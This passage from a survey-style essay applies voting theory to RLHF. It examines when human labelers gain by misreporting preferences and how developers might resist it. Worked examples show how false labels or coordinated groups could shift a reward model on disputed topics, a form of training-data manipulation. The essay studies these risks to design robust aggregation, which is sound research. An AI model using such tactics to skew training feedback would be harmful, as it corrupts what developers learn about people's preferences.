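If answers about the dispute are good or bad for reasons that also apply to other topics, such as accuracy, the honest labels among the other 999,800 comparisons also shape their scores and can outweigh the false ones. But if the dispute involves a feature that appears in none of those comparisons, only the 200 labels determine that feature's weight. False labels therefore have more influence on topics that share little with the rest of the data.

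The coverage measure κ in Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound also implies that what matters is the number of comparisons about the topic, not the size of the dataset. If a feature varies by one unit in a share *q* of a labeler's comparisons, independently of the other features, κ is at least 1/√*q*, or about 71 for *q* = 0.0002. Multiplying κ by the other factor in the bound replaces *n* with *nq*, the number of comparisons about the topic.

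The bound also requires good coverage from each labeler separately. At a rate of 200 in a million, one comparison in every 5,000 is about the dispute. A labeler with about 800 prompts, the average for InstructGPT's contractors, would usually see none, and the bound would give no useful guarantee on that topic.

When labelers report honestly, the usual performance guarantees for RLHF hold if the data cover the best behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues need the data to cover everything the model might do, because a strategic labeler may try to push the model towards behaviour that honest labelers would never choose. Collecting more comparisons of good answers therefore may not protect against misreports that favour bad ones.

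### Deciding one question at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues approach honest reporting differently. They study how a developer should combine preferences once people have reported them, rather than how to estimate preferences from labels. They keep the linear model but assume that each question the AI receives in deployment has two possible answers.

In voting by issues, each person is counted as favouring one of two answers to each question, and more support for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it. The developer ignores how strongly people claim to feel, so exaggeration has no effect. A false vote can only move the model towards the answer the voter likes less on that question, and it doesn't affect the other questions, so honesty is always the best strategy.

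Majority voting on each question is one example. Another is random dictatorship, in which the developer picks a person at random for each question and the model gives the answer that person prefers. People have no reason to misreport even if they don't know their chance of being picked, as long as their reports don't affect it. The developer usually needs only one model, because a model that answers partly at random can reproduce the average effect of the random picks.

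With the eleven labelers from before, random dictatorship gives answer *a* ten times out of eleven, for an average total benefit of about 9.0. Majority voting gives *a* every time, which achieves the best possible total of 9.9. With the successful misreport, the total was only 0.1.

These results are consistent with the 1/*k* bound, because its worst case requires a choice among at least three answers to the same question. A language model can usually give far more than three answers, which limits how much a method for two answers can reassure a developer.

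Random dictatorship also does badly when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. The model then usually follows the majority, and the loss of benefit has no upper limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers, where random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the achievable benefit. But in the data on AI answers, which came from 2,387 people, random dictatorship left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Standard RLHF and even the method that maximizes total benefit also left some people worse off than random choice.

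Surprisingly, in the same framework, standard pooled RLHF becomes a form of voting by issues and is strategyproof if labelers always pick the answer they prefer and questions come up in the same proportions in training and in use. This seems to conflict with the incentive to misreport that Siththaranjan and colleagues derive from the Borda count, but the trained model uses the scores differently in the two cases.

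In the earlier Borda example with 23 voters, two of B's supporters falsely ranked C last, which meant reporting that they preferred A to C when they really preferred C to A. This helped them because the rule picked one overall winner, and lowering C's score let B win. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model has no overall winner. The false labels make the AI give A more often when the choice is between A and C, which B's supporters dislike, and don't help them when the choice is between B and C.

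A developer who trains a model to find the single highest-scoring answer is closer to the Borda case. A mismatch between training and use also weakens the favourable result. If a question comes up often in training but rarely in use, a labeler loses little by answering it falsely and may gain from how that answer affects other questions. Collecting extra comparisons on difficult topics creates this mismatch, even though it improves coverage.

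Labelers who sometimes pick the answer they like less can also gain by always picking the one they prefer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who prefers *b* by a quarter of a point picks it 56% of the time, so always picking it would raise *b*'s share of their labels by 44 percentage points. Someone who prefers *b* by five points already picks it 99.3% of the time and can barely exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues accordingly show that RLHF comes very close to the strategyproof rule when labelers have clear preferences on every question.

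Whether constant support for *b* is a misreport depends on why the labeler's choices would otherwise vary. If their opinion changes from one day to the next, choosing *b* on a day when *a* seems better is a false report. If they always like *b* slightly more, choosing it every time is honest, but the Bradley-Terry model will estimate a strong preference where there is only a slight one.

### Honest feedback is already imperfect

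The best possible model is the wrong baseline for all these losses, because RLHF can fall well short of it even if nobody misreports. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this shortfall by dividing the best achievable average benefit by the trained model's average benefit. They call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. A distortion of 2 means that some group of users may get only half the benefit they could have had.

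In their model, an answer's benefit to a user lies between 0 and 1, and a number β describes how closely people's choices follow differences in benefit. With β = 5, someone who gets a benefit of 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

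For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method delivers only about 39% of the achievable benefit in the worst case. Comparisons from many people with different preferences don't contain enough information about how much each person cares.

Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, and at most on the order of β². When training must keep the model close to its starting point, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, searches for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of this method stays near β/2 in both settings.

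Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF itself doesn't cause the exponential loss. They study a version that limits extreme scores, and trace the loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model tends to give. Without that mismatch, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. The mismatch can therefore do serious damage even when every label is honest, and an observer who compares a trained model with the best possible one could easily blame strategic labelers for that damage.

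The harm from misreporting is the difference between the model that honest labels would have produced and the model that the actual labels produced. With the eleven labelers, honest labels would have produced the best possible model, so the misreport caused the whole loss of 9.8. In other cases, a misreport can partly correct a fault in the model that honest labels would have produced.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of such a fault. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts low-income students badly.

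Suppose 60 high-income students prefer application deadlines, then grant information, then campus photos, and 40 low-income students prefer grant information, then deadlines, then photos. Suppose that showing grant information instead of deadlines raises each low-income student's benefit by 10 points and lowers each high-income student's by 1 point. With honest labels, deadlines win the Borda count by 160 to 140. If the low-income students falsely rank deadlines last, grant information wins by 140 to 120, and the average benefit rises by 3.4 points. But if the high-income students then falsely rank grant information last, its score drops to 80, deadlines win again, and the gain disappears.

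## Theory of voters who do not know the ballots or the rule

In the last example, the low-income students could plan their misreport only if they knew that deadlines were narrowly ahead, that the chatbot's training resembled a Borda count, and that the high-income students would stay honest. Most labelers know none of this. Voting theorists have studied each kind of ignorance, usually one at a time.

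### When the other ballots are unknown

Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, describe what a voter knows by listing every set of ballots that the others might have cast, as far as this voter can tell. Call this list *E*, and let *r* be the voting rule. A false ballot *U* is a dominating manipulation if it never gives this voter a worse winner than the honest ballot *V*, and sometimes gives a better one:

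$$r(P \cup \{U\}) \succeq r(P \cup \{V\}) \text{ for every } P \in E, \text{ and } r(P \cup \{U\}) \succ r(P \cup \{V\}) \text{ for at least one } P \in E$$

A voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no dominating manipulation under the Borda count or any Condorcet-consistent rule (one that elects the candidate who beats each rival one-on-one whenever such a candidate exists). The same holds for any rule that gives points for positions on the ballot, if there are at least 6(*m* − 2) other voters, where *m* is the number of candidates. This minimum is six other voters for three candidates and 48 for ten.

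Under the Borda count, for example, suppose a voter who prefers A to B and B to C ranks B last to help A. This takes a point from B and gives it to C. If the other ballots leave B and C tied and A far behind, the honest ballot elects B and the false one elects C. Any false ranking puts some candidate below another whom the voter likes less, and a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots can't rule out that the election is between those two.

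According to Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, most rules also remain immune if the voter learns only who is currently winning, though they don't spell out a proof. For example, suppose the same voter hears that C is ahead under plurality rule. Voting for B instead of A helps if B is just behind C, but it wastes the chance to elect A if A is just behind C. The voter could tell which is true from the current scores. If B and C have 40 votes each and A has 10, A can't win, so the voter can switch to B without losing anything.

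A voter who knows only the current winner of an election can't tell which lie would help. A chatbot user sees no tallies either, but if the company averages ratings, the user can tell which way to exaggerate from how the model behaves now. Suppose users rate how much detail they want from 0 to 10, and the company sets the level to the mean. A user who wants a 3 sees that the model is at 6, the mean of *n* other people's ratings. An honest 3 moves the level to (6*n* + 3)/(*n* + 1), and a false 0 moves it to 6*n*/(*n* + 1). With one other rater, these are 4.5 and 3. With two they are 5 and 4, and with more the false rating still brings the level closer to 3 than the honest one does, without passing it. The user can therefore exaggerate safely without knowing how many people gave ratings or what any of them gave.

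Users can also learn more than the model's most common answer by asking the same question repeatedly. If they ask it 100 times and get answer *a* 60 times and answer *b* 40 times, they know that the two are close. But they still don't know whether ten labels or ten million produced that result, so they can't tell how many false labels would reverse it.

### When a lie is hard to work out

A voter who knows almost everything about the other ballots may still struggle to find a useful false ballot. With full information, a single voter can quickly work out the best ballot under the Borda count. But Conitzer, Walsh and Xia prove that if the voter doesn't know the order of up to four pairs of candidates on each of the other ballots, deciding whether a dominating manipulation exists is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of candidates grows.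 Under plurality rule, the same problem can still be solved quickly.

NP-hardness offers only limited protection against manipulation because it concerns the worst cases. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia themselves call computational complexity a weak barrier, since earlier work suggests that voters can often find a manipulation easily.

The difficulty also depends on whether the voter wants a ballot that might succeed or one that is certain to. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2018) considers a voter who wants one particular candidate to win. Under the Borda count, it is hard to work out whether some ballot would succeed for at least one way of filling in the missing information. It is easy for a single voter, but hard for a group, to work out whether some ballot would succeed for every way of filling it in.

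### Voters who take risks

The immunity results cover only cautious voters, who refuse any lie that might make things worse. Suppose an election uses the Borda count, with ties going to B, and a voter values electing A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0. The voter thinks there is a 90% chance that the other ballots put B one point ahead of A, with C far behind, and a 10% chance that they put B and C level, with A far behind. An honest ballot elects B in both cases, which is worth 5. Ranking B last elects A in the first case and C in the second, which is worth 9 on average. A voter who cares about the average would therefore lie, but a cautious voter would not because the lie might elect C.

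In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically, to see how well a voter could do without knowing the other ballots. They simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, under eight voting rules. Each network received one voter's benefit from each candidate and one of six kinds of partial information about the electorate, such as the number of first choices for each candidate or which candidate the majority preferred in each pair. It then produced a ranking to submit, out of 720 possible rankings when there were six candidates.

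The researchers measured the average gain over an honest ballot, as a share of the gap between the voter's best and worst candidates. Even a fully informed voter gained less than a tenth of this gap on average. How much of that gain a partly informed voter could get depended on the rule:

| Rule | Who wins | What the networks achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first choices | High gains. The order of the candidates by first choices was about as useful as the exact counts |
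| Borda count | The candidate with the most points for position | High gains, even for small networks. The size of each majority was more useful than just knowing who had it |
| Black's | The candidate who beats every rival one-on-one, or else the Borda winner | Substantial gains, apparently because of the Borda count |
| Instant runoff | The last candidate left after repeated elimination | Low gains from most kinds of information, although a fully informed voter did well |
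| Nanson | The last candidate left after repeated elimination of those with below-average Borda scores | Gains in two of the three types of simulated electorate |
| Stable Voting | A version of Split Cycle that breaks more ties | Almost no gains with 11 voters, more with 10 |
| Split Cycle | A candidate who is still unbeaten after the weakest majority in every cycle is ignored | Among the lowest gains, and none in one type of electorate |
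| Minimax | The candidate whose worst one-on-one defeat is narrowest | Among the lowest gains, and none in one type of electorate |

Networks that knew only who would win if everyone voted honestly achieved 30–40% of a fully informed voter's gain under instant runoff, and almost none of it under Minimax and Split Cycle. This limited information is the closest to what a chatbot user sees.

The Borda count therefore resists manipulation by a cautious voter who knows nothing, but not by one who knows a little and accepts some risk. This is worrying for AI training because the standard reward-model fit resembles the Borda count. However, each network trained on about 600 batches of 512 elections, and for every election the researchers supplied the ballot that would have worked best. Nobody tells labelers which false label would have worked best, although Holliday and colleagues point out that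 people could use a neural network to help them.

They chose small elections because one voter can almost never change the result of a large one. They didn't measure how much the false ballots harmed the other voters, so their results show only how tempting it is to misreport under each rule.

### When the rule is unknown

Holliday and Pacuit study the opposite case, a voter who knows every ballot but not which of several rules will decide the election. They distinguish three standards for deciding when to lie. A sure manipulation gives a better result than an honest vote under every possible rule. A safe manipulation gives a better result under at least one rule and never a worse one. An expected manipulation is more likely to give a better result than a worse one.

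Uncertainty about the rule can greatly reduce sure manipulation. In these small elections, every set of ballots is equally likely:

| Candidates and voters | Rules the voter considers possible | Elections in which someone has a sure manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 candidates, 4 voters | Borda count | 25% |
| 3 candidates, 4 voters | Nanson | 15% |
| 3 candidates, 4 voters | Borda count or Nanson | 0% |
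| 3 candidates, 7 voters | Plurality | 29% |
| 3 candidates, 7 voters | Instant runoff | 9% |
| 3 candidates, 7 voters | Plurality or instant runoff | 9% |

Holliday and Pacuit prove that, with three candidates and at least four voters, sure manipulation is impossible when a voter does not know whether the rule is the Borda count or Nanson. The result fails with four candidates. Suppose one voter ranks them A, B, C, D, another ranks them B, D, C, A, and two more rank them C, A, B, D. Ten of the eleven rules in the study elect C. If the first voter copies the second voter's ballot, all ten give a tie between B and C. The first voter prefers this tie to a win for C, so this voter can gain without knowing which of the ten rules applies.

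Safe manipulation is harder to prevent, and uncertainty about the rule can even make it more common. With three candidates and seven voters, more elections allow a safe manipulation when voters are unsure whether the rule is the Borda count or instant runoff than when they know which of the two it is.

The earlier election with 23 voters shows how this happens. Two of B's supporters could gain by ranking C last under the Borda count, or by ranking C first under instant runoff. Neither lie changes the winner under the other rule. Instant runoff still elects A if they rank C last, and the Borda count still elects C if they rank C first. The two voters therefore have two safe manipulations but no sure one, because they know that a lie would help but not which lie. *Strategic Voting and the Logic of Knowledge* (2013) gives an example of the same situation under the Borda count, with uncertainty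 about the ballots. Not knowing the rule makes these two voters less likely to succeed, but it doesn't give them a reason to be honest.

The right standard for AI feedback depends on the consequences of lying. Holliday and Pacuit justify the sure standard with a hiring committee whose members know each other's real opinions, so anyone who submits a false ranking faces social consequences. An anonymous user who clicks thumbs down faces none, which makes the safe standard more realistic.

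The choice between the sure and safe standards matters because users can't rule out that the company ignores their feedback altogether. That possibility means no lie is sure to help, so every user would be honest under the sure standard. It makes no difference under the safe standard, because a rating the company ignores can't hurt the user who gave it.

Expected manipulation allows the most lies, including some that backfire. Suppose two voters rank C, B, A, two rank A, C, B, and one ranks B, A, C. The rule may be the Borda count, instant runoff, or Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score. One of the voters who like C best considers submitting B, A, C:

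| Rule | Winner with an honest ballot | Winner with the false ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C | A |
| Instant runoff | A | B |
| Baldwin | A | B |

If the three rules are equally likely, the lie has a two in three chance of helping and counts as an expected manipulation. But if this voter values C at 10 points, B at 3 and A at 0, the honest ballot yields 3.3 points on average and the false one only 2. A voter who considers only how likely a lie is to help, and not how much they could gain or lose, can end up worse off.

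### When both are unknown

Holliday and Pacuit say that a full analysis should combine uncertainty about the rule with uncertainty about the ballots. The example of three people rating an AI response shows why. Suppose the first rater wants a 3 and knows that the others will both say 6. Reporting 0 is then safe whether the company uses the mean or the median, because it moves the mean closer to 3 and does not change the median.

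The others might instead say 2 and 6. Reporting 1 would then move the mean from 3.67 to exactly 3, but the median from 3 to 2. The next table shows the results of reporting 1 in all four cases, assuming the other two raters are honest. The total loss is the sum of the distances between the final rating and each person's true view.

| Others' ratings | Rule | Final rating if the first rater reports 3 | Final rating if they report 1 | Total loss, reporting 3 | Total loss, reporting 1 |
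|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | Mean | 5 | 4.33 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 6 and 6 | Median | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 6 | Mean | 3.67 | 3 | 4.67 | 4 |
| 2 and 6 | Median | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A rater can safely report 1 if they know either that the company uses the mean or that the others said 6 and 6. Only a rater who knows neither takes a risk by reporting 1, and that risk comes entirely from the last row. Hiding the rule therefore gives the company little protection from raters who can guess the others' ratings, and hiding the ratings gives it little protection from raters who can guess the rule.

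A risk-taker may lie even when they know neither the ballots nor the rule. If all four cases are equally likely, reporting 1 reduces the average distance between the final rating and the first rater's 3 from 1.42 to 1.33, but raises the average total loss from 3.92 to 4.17. In the last row, the lie leaves both the rater and the group worse off, so people who lie without knowing the rule can do damage that better-informed liars would avoid.

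### Why knowing what others want may not be enough

A voter who knows what everyone else wants may still not know how the others will vote, because their votes also depend on what they know. In *Simultaneous manipulation under incomplete information*, Veselova and Karabekyan therefore compare voters who ignore other people's strategic behaviour with voters who expect it.

In *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?*, Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Saffidine (2018) show what difference it makes to know other voters' preferences. Two children, Leela and Sunil, vote on a film. Both like *Cars* best, then *Brave*, then *Alice in Wonderland*. Their mother breaks ties in favour of *Brave* over *Alice*, and *Alice* over *Cars*. Leela knows Sunil's preferences, but Sunil thinks Leela's may be the reverse of his own.

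If Sunil votes for *Cars* and Leela votes for *Alice*, the tie goes to *Alice*, his least favourite film. Sunil, being cautious, therefore votes for *Brave*, which wins even though both children would rather watch *Cars*.

Next, suppose Sunil finds out what Leela likes, but she doesn't know that he has. Each child now knows the other's preferences. But Leela still thinks Sunil may vote for *Brave*, and if he does, *Brave* wins however she votes. If she judges each vote by its worst possible result, she has no reason to prefer a vote for *Cars*. The children lack common knowledge. If Leela tells Sunil what she likes, both know that both know, and each has a good reason to vote for *Cars* if the other does.

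The lack of common knowledge among labelers can prevent harmful coordination in the same way. In the earlier example of a political dispute, one group's side got 95 of the 200 labels when everyone was honest, so it needed six false labels for a majority. The group's members gave 60 honest labels against their own side. Suppose each came from a different member, who gains 5 points if their side wins and loses 1 point for giving a false label, because the company may close the account of anyone it catches.

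If these 60 people can't communicate, each has to guess what the others will do. One person's false label decides the outcome only if exactly five of the other 59 also lie. If the others lie independently and with the same probability, the chance that exactly five lie is at most about 18%. The expected gain from lying is then at most about 0.9 points, which is less than the 1 point the liar loses. But if six of them agree to lie, each gains 5 points and loses 1.

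This protection disappears when each false label has an effect on its own. A false 0 lowers a mean no matter what anyone else reports, so one person can lower it alone.

Voters who do not know the ballots also have more trouble coordinating in helpful ways. In the plurality election where 60 of 100 voters liked C least, a poll helped A's and B's supporters unite behind A. Without a poll, if each of the 60 picked A or B at random, A or B would get more than C's 40 votes less than 1% of the time.

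Labelers need such compromises less because they usually compare answers two at a time. They can honestly report that they prefer both A and B to C, so C loses both comparisons by 60 to 40. But without knowing the others' reports, they can't respond to strategic labelers. The two raters who wanted a 6 could cancel out a false 0 by reporting 9 each, but only if they expected it.

An organized group can restore common knowledge among its members. Members who see each other reply to a post in a shared forum know that they have all read it. The group can also pool what its members know. Bakhtiari and colleagues treat a group that communicates as knowing whatever follows from its members' combined knowledge.

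Suppose one member knows that the second rater will say 6, and another member knows that the third rater will. Neither knows enough to be sure that a false 0 is safe under the mean. If the remaining rating were 0, an honest 3 would produce a mean of exactly 3, and the lie would lower it to 2. Together, the two members know that both ratings will be 6 and that the lie is safe.

The lack of common knowledge hinders individuals acting alone, including those who might defend the honest result, but does little to stop an organized group.

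### Can developers rely on secrecy?

A developer could hide both the ratings and the rule. Conitzer and colleagues, whose 2024 paper supplied the rating example, say this may weaken the incentive to misreport. But they warn that developers often can't guarantee that people will stay ignorant, just as hiding how a computer works often fails to keep it secure. Contractors read the labeling instructions, employees change jobs, and researchers publish training methods. Users can also experiment to learn how the model responds to their feedback.

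If only some raters find out how the company combines ratings, the result may be worse than if all of them know. When the company used the mean and the raters' true views were 3, 6 and 6, the group did worse if only the first rater lied than if everyone was honest or everyone lied. If only the first rater knows the rule, probably only that rater will lie.

The way an organizer creates uncertainty about the rule can reveal the rule. With three candidates and six voters, letting people think that the rule may be either the Borda count or instant runoff reduces safe manipulation compared with an announced Borda count, but not compared with announced instant runoff. Holliday and Pacuit note that a well-informed voter could therefore infer that the organizer intends to use the Borda count, because an organizer who planned to use instant runoff would have no reason to create this uncertainty.

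Secrecy also makes it harder to hold the developer to account. In the election with 23 voters, the Borda count elects C and instant runoff elects A. A third method, ranked pairs, elects B. It accepts one-on-one majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that contradicts those already accepted. Here it accepts that C beats A by 15 to 8 and B beats C by 13 to 10, then skips A's 12 to 11 win over B. An organizer who sees the ballots before choosing a rule can therefore get any of the three candidates elected and defend the rule as a standard method.

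Holliday and Pacuit say the organizer should choose the rule before seeing any ballots, and can tell voters afterwards which one it was. That works for a hiring committee that votes once. But an AI developer collects feedback continuously, so if it explains how it combined last month's labels, people learn how to influence next month's result, unless it keeps changing the rule. If the developer never explains, labelers can't check whether it treated their judgements fairly. Conitzer and colleagues recommend transparency and accountability instead, arguing that these can help a system reflect its stakeholders fairly.

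Developers can also test how well a rule resists manipulation by people who know it. An and Du suggest treating manipulation of learned voting rules as a security problem. A developer would measure how often small groups manage to change the result, train the rule on examples of these attacks, and decide how much average benefit to give up for more resistance. Some lies would still work, because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also applies to rules learned by a neural network.

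## Theory and simulation of repeated feedback

In an election, voters who lose out because of a strategic vote can't respond until the next election. People who rate AI answers can respond in the next round. In the earlier rating example, one person wants a 3, two want a 6, and the company uses the mean. Suppose they now rate the same kind of answer every week:

| Week | Ratings | Mean | Total distance from true views | Total squared distance |
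|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: everyone is honest | 3, 6, 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2: the first rater lies | 0, 6, 6 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 3: the other two respond | 0, 9, 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

After week 3, nobody can gain by changing their rating. The first rater would like a lower mean but can't go below 0, and the other two have the result they wanted. Lying has left the first rater three points from their ideal, compared with two when everyone was honest.

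Whether the group is worse off depends on the measure of harm. Total distance has fallen from 4 to 3, but total squared distance has risen from 6 to 9. Squaring makes one person's miss of three points count nine times as much as a miss of one. The honest mean always gives the lowest squared total, so any lie that shifts the mean does harm by that measure. Total distance is lowest at the median of the true views, which is 6, and the exaggerated ratings happen to produce a mean of 6.

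The threat of retaliation deters the first rater only if the other two stay honest until someone else exaggerates. If they exaggerate even when the first rater honestly reports 3, they can each report 7.5 and still get their 6. If they do wait, a first rater who lies gains one point in each week before they respond and loses one in each week after. Over a contract with six weekly deliveries, the first rater gains overall from lying if the others take more than three weeks to respond.

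### False ratings in later models

The ratings 0, 9 and 9 stay in the company's data and greatly overstate how much the three people disagree. Their standard deviation is 4.2, compared with 1.4 for the honest ratings.

The exaggerations balance each other only when the company averages them into a model that all three raters share. Suppose the company later uses the same data to build a personal model for each rater. The first rater gets a 0 and the other two get a 9, so each is three points from what they want. Honest ratings would have given all three what they want. If the company instead builds another shared model but uses the median, the result is 9 and the total distance is 12, compared with 3 for the median of honest ratings.

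Later honest ratings can dilute the effect of an old lie. If the first rater lies in one week out of six and nobody responds, the company's average of all 18 ratings is 4.83 instead of 5. But the effect fades slowly if the company rarely collects new ratings on the same topic.

### What people learn between rounds

Repetition also lets a labeler who doesn't know the aggregation rule learn it by trial. In the group of three, the first rater only has to switch from 3 to 0 and see whether the result changes. It changes under the mean but not under the median.

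In a larger group, random variation hides the effect. Suppose 100 people rate each week, and each person's rating varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. The mean then varies by about 0.2 points, while one person's switch from 3 to 0 moves it by only 0.03. To be reasonably sure of the effect, this person would need about 360 weeks of honest ratings and 360 of dishonest ones, or about 14 years in total. Ten people who switch together would move the mean by 0.3 points and would need only about four weeks of each.

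Interim results can make such experiments unnecessary. In *Lie on the Fly*, Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues (2019) simulated an organizer who runs a Borda count by asking one voter at a time to compare two candidates. Before each question, the organizer tells the voter which candidates can still win. Suppose a voter prefers A to B and B to C, but only B and C can still win. When the organizer asks about A and B, the voter falsely chooses B, which gives B an extra point against C.

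The voters can't take back earlier answers, and the organizer notices contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Each voter assumes everyone else is honest and lies whenever a lie might help and can't hurt.

The simulations used real people's rankings of sushi, T-shirts and courses. On average, voters lied in only 0.3–0.5% of their answers. The highest rate was 1.1%, with four voters and seven candidates, or at most about one lie per election. But when the organizer chose questions at random, the lies changed the winner in 9–16% of elections, depending on the data. Naamani-Dery and colleagues conclude that manipulation poses no big threat in practice, but a different winner in about one election in eight seems like a lot of damage for so few lies.

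The paper also tests a careful organizer, who whenever possible asks about two candidates who can both still win. A lie about these two might elect the one the voter likes less, so a cautious voter answers honestly. The careful organizer reduced lying further. According to the paper, this approach can require more questions, although with randomly chosen questions it required fewer in three of the four data sets.

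An AI developer could imitate this by collecting comparisons only between answers the model might really give. But Kleine Buening and colleagues found that protecting against strategic labelers requires data on everything the model might do. Labelers also have more freedom than these voters, because contradictory judgements are common in preference data and reward models treat them as noise.

### Weighting labelers by their accuracy

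Repeated feedback gives each labeler a track record, which a developer can use to decide how much weight to give them. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a scheme that runs in rounds, for example once a week:

1. The current model produces pairs of answers to a set of prompts. For each pair, every labeler reports a probability between 0 and 1 that the first answer is better.
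2. The developer takes a weighted average of these reports, with equal weights in the first round, and trains the model on the result.
3. Customers use the new model, and the developer learns from their experience which answer in each pair was better. The developer then lowers each labeler's weight according to their errors.

With *m* pairs in round *t*, the weight of labeler *i* changes as follows:

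$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(\hat p_{ij} - p_j\bigr)^2\right)$$

Here *p̂<sub>ij</sub>* is the labeler's report on pair *j*, *p<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the first answer proved better and 0 if it didn't, and α controls how strongly the developer penalizes errors. Every weight shrinks over time, but only the relative weights matter.

Under squared error, labelers keep the most weight by reporting honestly. A labeler who thinks the first answer has a 70% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.3 if they exaggerate and report 1. With five labelers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. If the 70% estimate is accurate in every round, an honest labeler ends up with about three times the weight of one who always exaggerates.

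They also prove a limit on regret, which is the total squared error of the combined reports minus that of the most accurate labeler. With *N* labelers and *T* rounds,

$$R(T) \le 3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, whereas under a plain average it can stay constant. But it may shrink slowly. With five labelers and 100 rounds, the upper bound is 0.27 per round, which guarantees almost nothing, because a labeler who always reports 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.25. Reducing the bound to 0.027 takes 10,000 rounds, or about 190 years of weekly feedback. In simulations with randomly generated preferences, average regret fell as the number of rounds grew.

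The proof of honesty assumes that labelers want as much weight as possible over time and don't care how that weight affects the model. This assumption also explains why Hao and Duan find that the median fails to keep labelers honest, although it was strategyproof in the rating example. In their version, only the labeler who supplies the median gets weight, so labelers all report the same arbitrary number to have a chance of being the median. Someone who cares about the result has no reason to do that. Kleine Buening and colleagues think it more realistic to assume that labelers care about the final model.

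A labeler who cares about the model can build up weight and then use it. Lying in the last round carries no penalty, because there is no future weight to lose. Lying about a single topic also loses the labeler little weight. Suppose each round has 50 pairs of answers, one of which concerns a dispute. The labeler thinks the first answer in every pair has a 70% chance of being better, but always reports 0 for the disputed pair. After 100 rounds, the labeler has about 11% less weight than if they had always been honest.

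The scheme also penalizes honest labelers whose tastes differ from the majority's. It treats one answer in each pair as correct, based on customers' experience. Suppose customers prefer the first answer 80% of the time. A labeler who shares the majority's taste and reports 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.16, while one with the opposite taste who honestly reports 0.2 has an average squared error of 0.52. After 100 rounds, the first labeler has about 90 times as much weight as the second. The second can keep their weight only by reporting 0.8, which describes other people's preferences instead of their own.

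This may suit a company that only wants to predict what most customers like, but it defeats the purpose of asking people with different values. Some methods don't need a correct answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that can elicit honest subjective judgements when nobody can observe the truth. But Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that payments are often impractical.

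### Limiting how often people can claim to care strongly

A developer who collects feedback repeatedly can also limit exaggeration without judging anyone's accuracy. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that when people face many similar decisions, limiting how often each person can make each claim can make lying almost useless.

In their simplest example, two people choose between *a* and *b*. Each prefers one option by 1 point or by 2, and all four possibilities are equally likely. When the two disagree, the one who cares more should win. But if the organizer asks how much they care, both will say 2. The best the organizer can do with a single decision is to hold a vote and toss a coin if the two disagree, which achieves six sevenths of the possible gain over choosing at random.

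Suppose there are 100 such decisions, and each person must claim a strong preference for *a* exactly 25 times, a weak preference for *a* 25 times, and the same for *b*. Falsely claiming a strong preference on one decision uses up a claim that the person may need for a decision they care about more. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that people then do best by being as truthful as these quotas allow. As the number of decisions grows, the results approach those that complete honesty would give.

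The budget forces some lies, because few people making 100 decisions will have exactly 25 preferences of each kind. The average person has to misstate about 7. With 800 decisions, roughly the number of prompts per InstructGPT contractor, it is about 20, or 2.4%. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected the original theorem, because people may choose to lie more often than the budget requires. If a forced lie on one decision would hurt someone badly, they may prefer two less harmful lies on others. With four kinds of preference, people may tell up to three times as many lies as necessary, but the share of lies still becomes negligible as the number of decisions grows.

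An AI developer could apply the idea by letting each labeler mark only a quarter of their comparisons as strong preferences. This would limit exaggeration, but the theorem's assumptions fit AI feedback badly:

- **The organizer knows how often each person has each preference.** If a labeler really has strong preferences in 40% of comparisons and the budget allows 25%, the labeler has to misstate at least 15%, however many comparisons there are.
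- **The decisions are independent of each other.** A label that trains a shared model also affects answers to other prompts, so a labeler may gain by spending strong claims on whichever comparisons generalize most.
- **People's preferences are independent of each other.** With three or more people, the scheme looks for groups whose claims match too closely and replaces them with random ones. This protects against coordinated lying, but it would also discard honest claims from people who share a political outlook.
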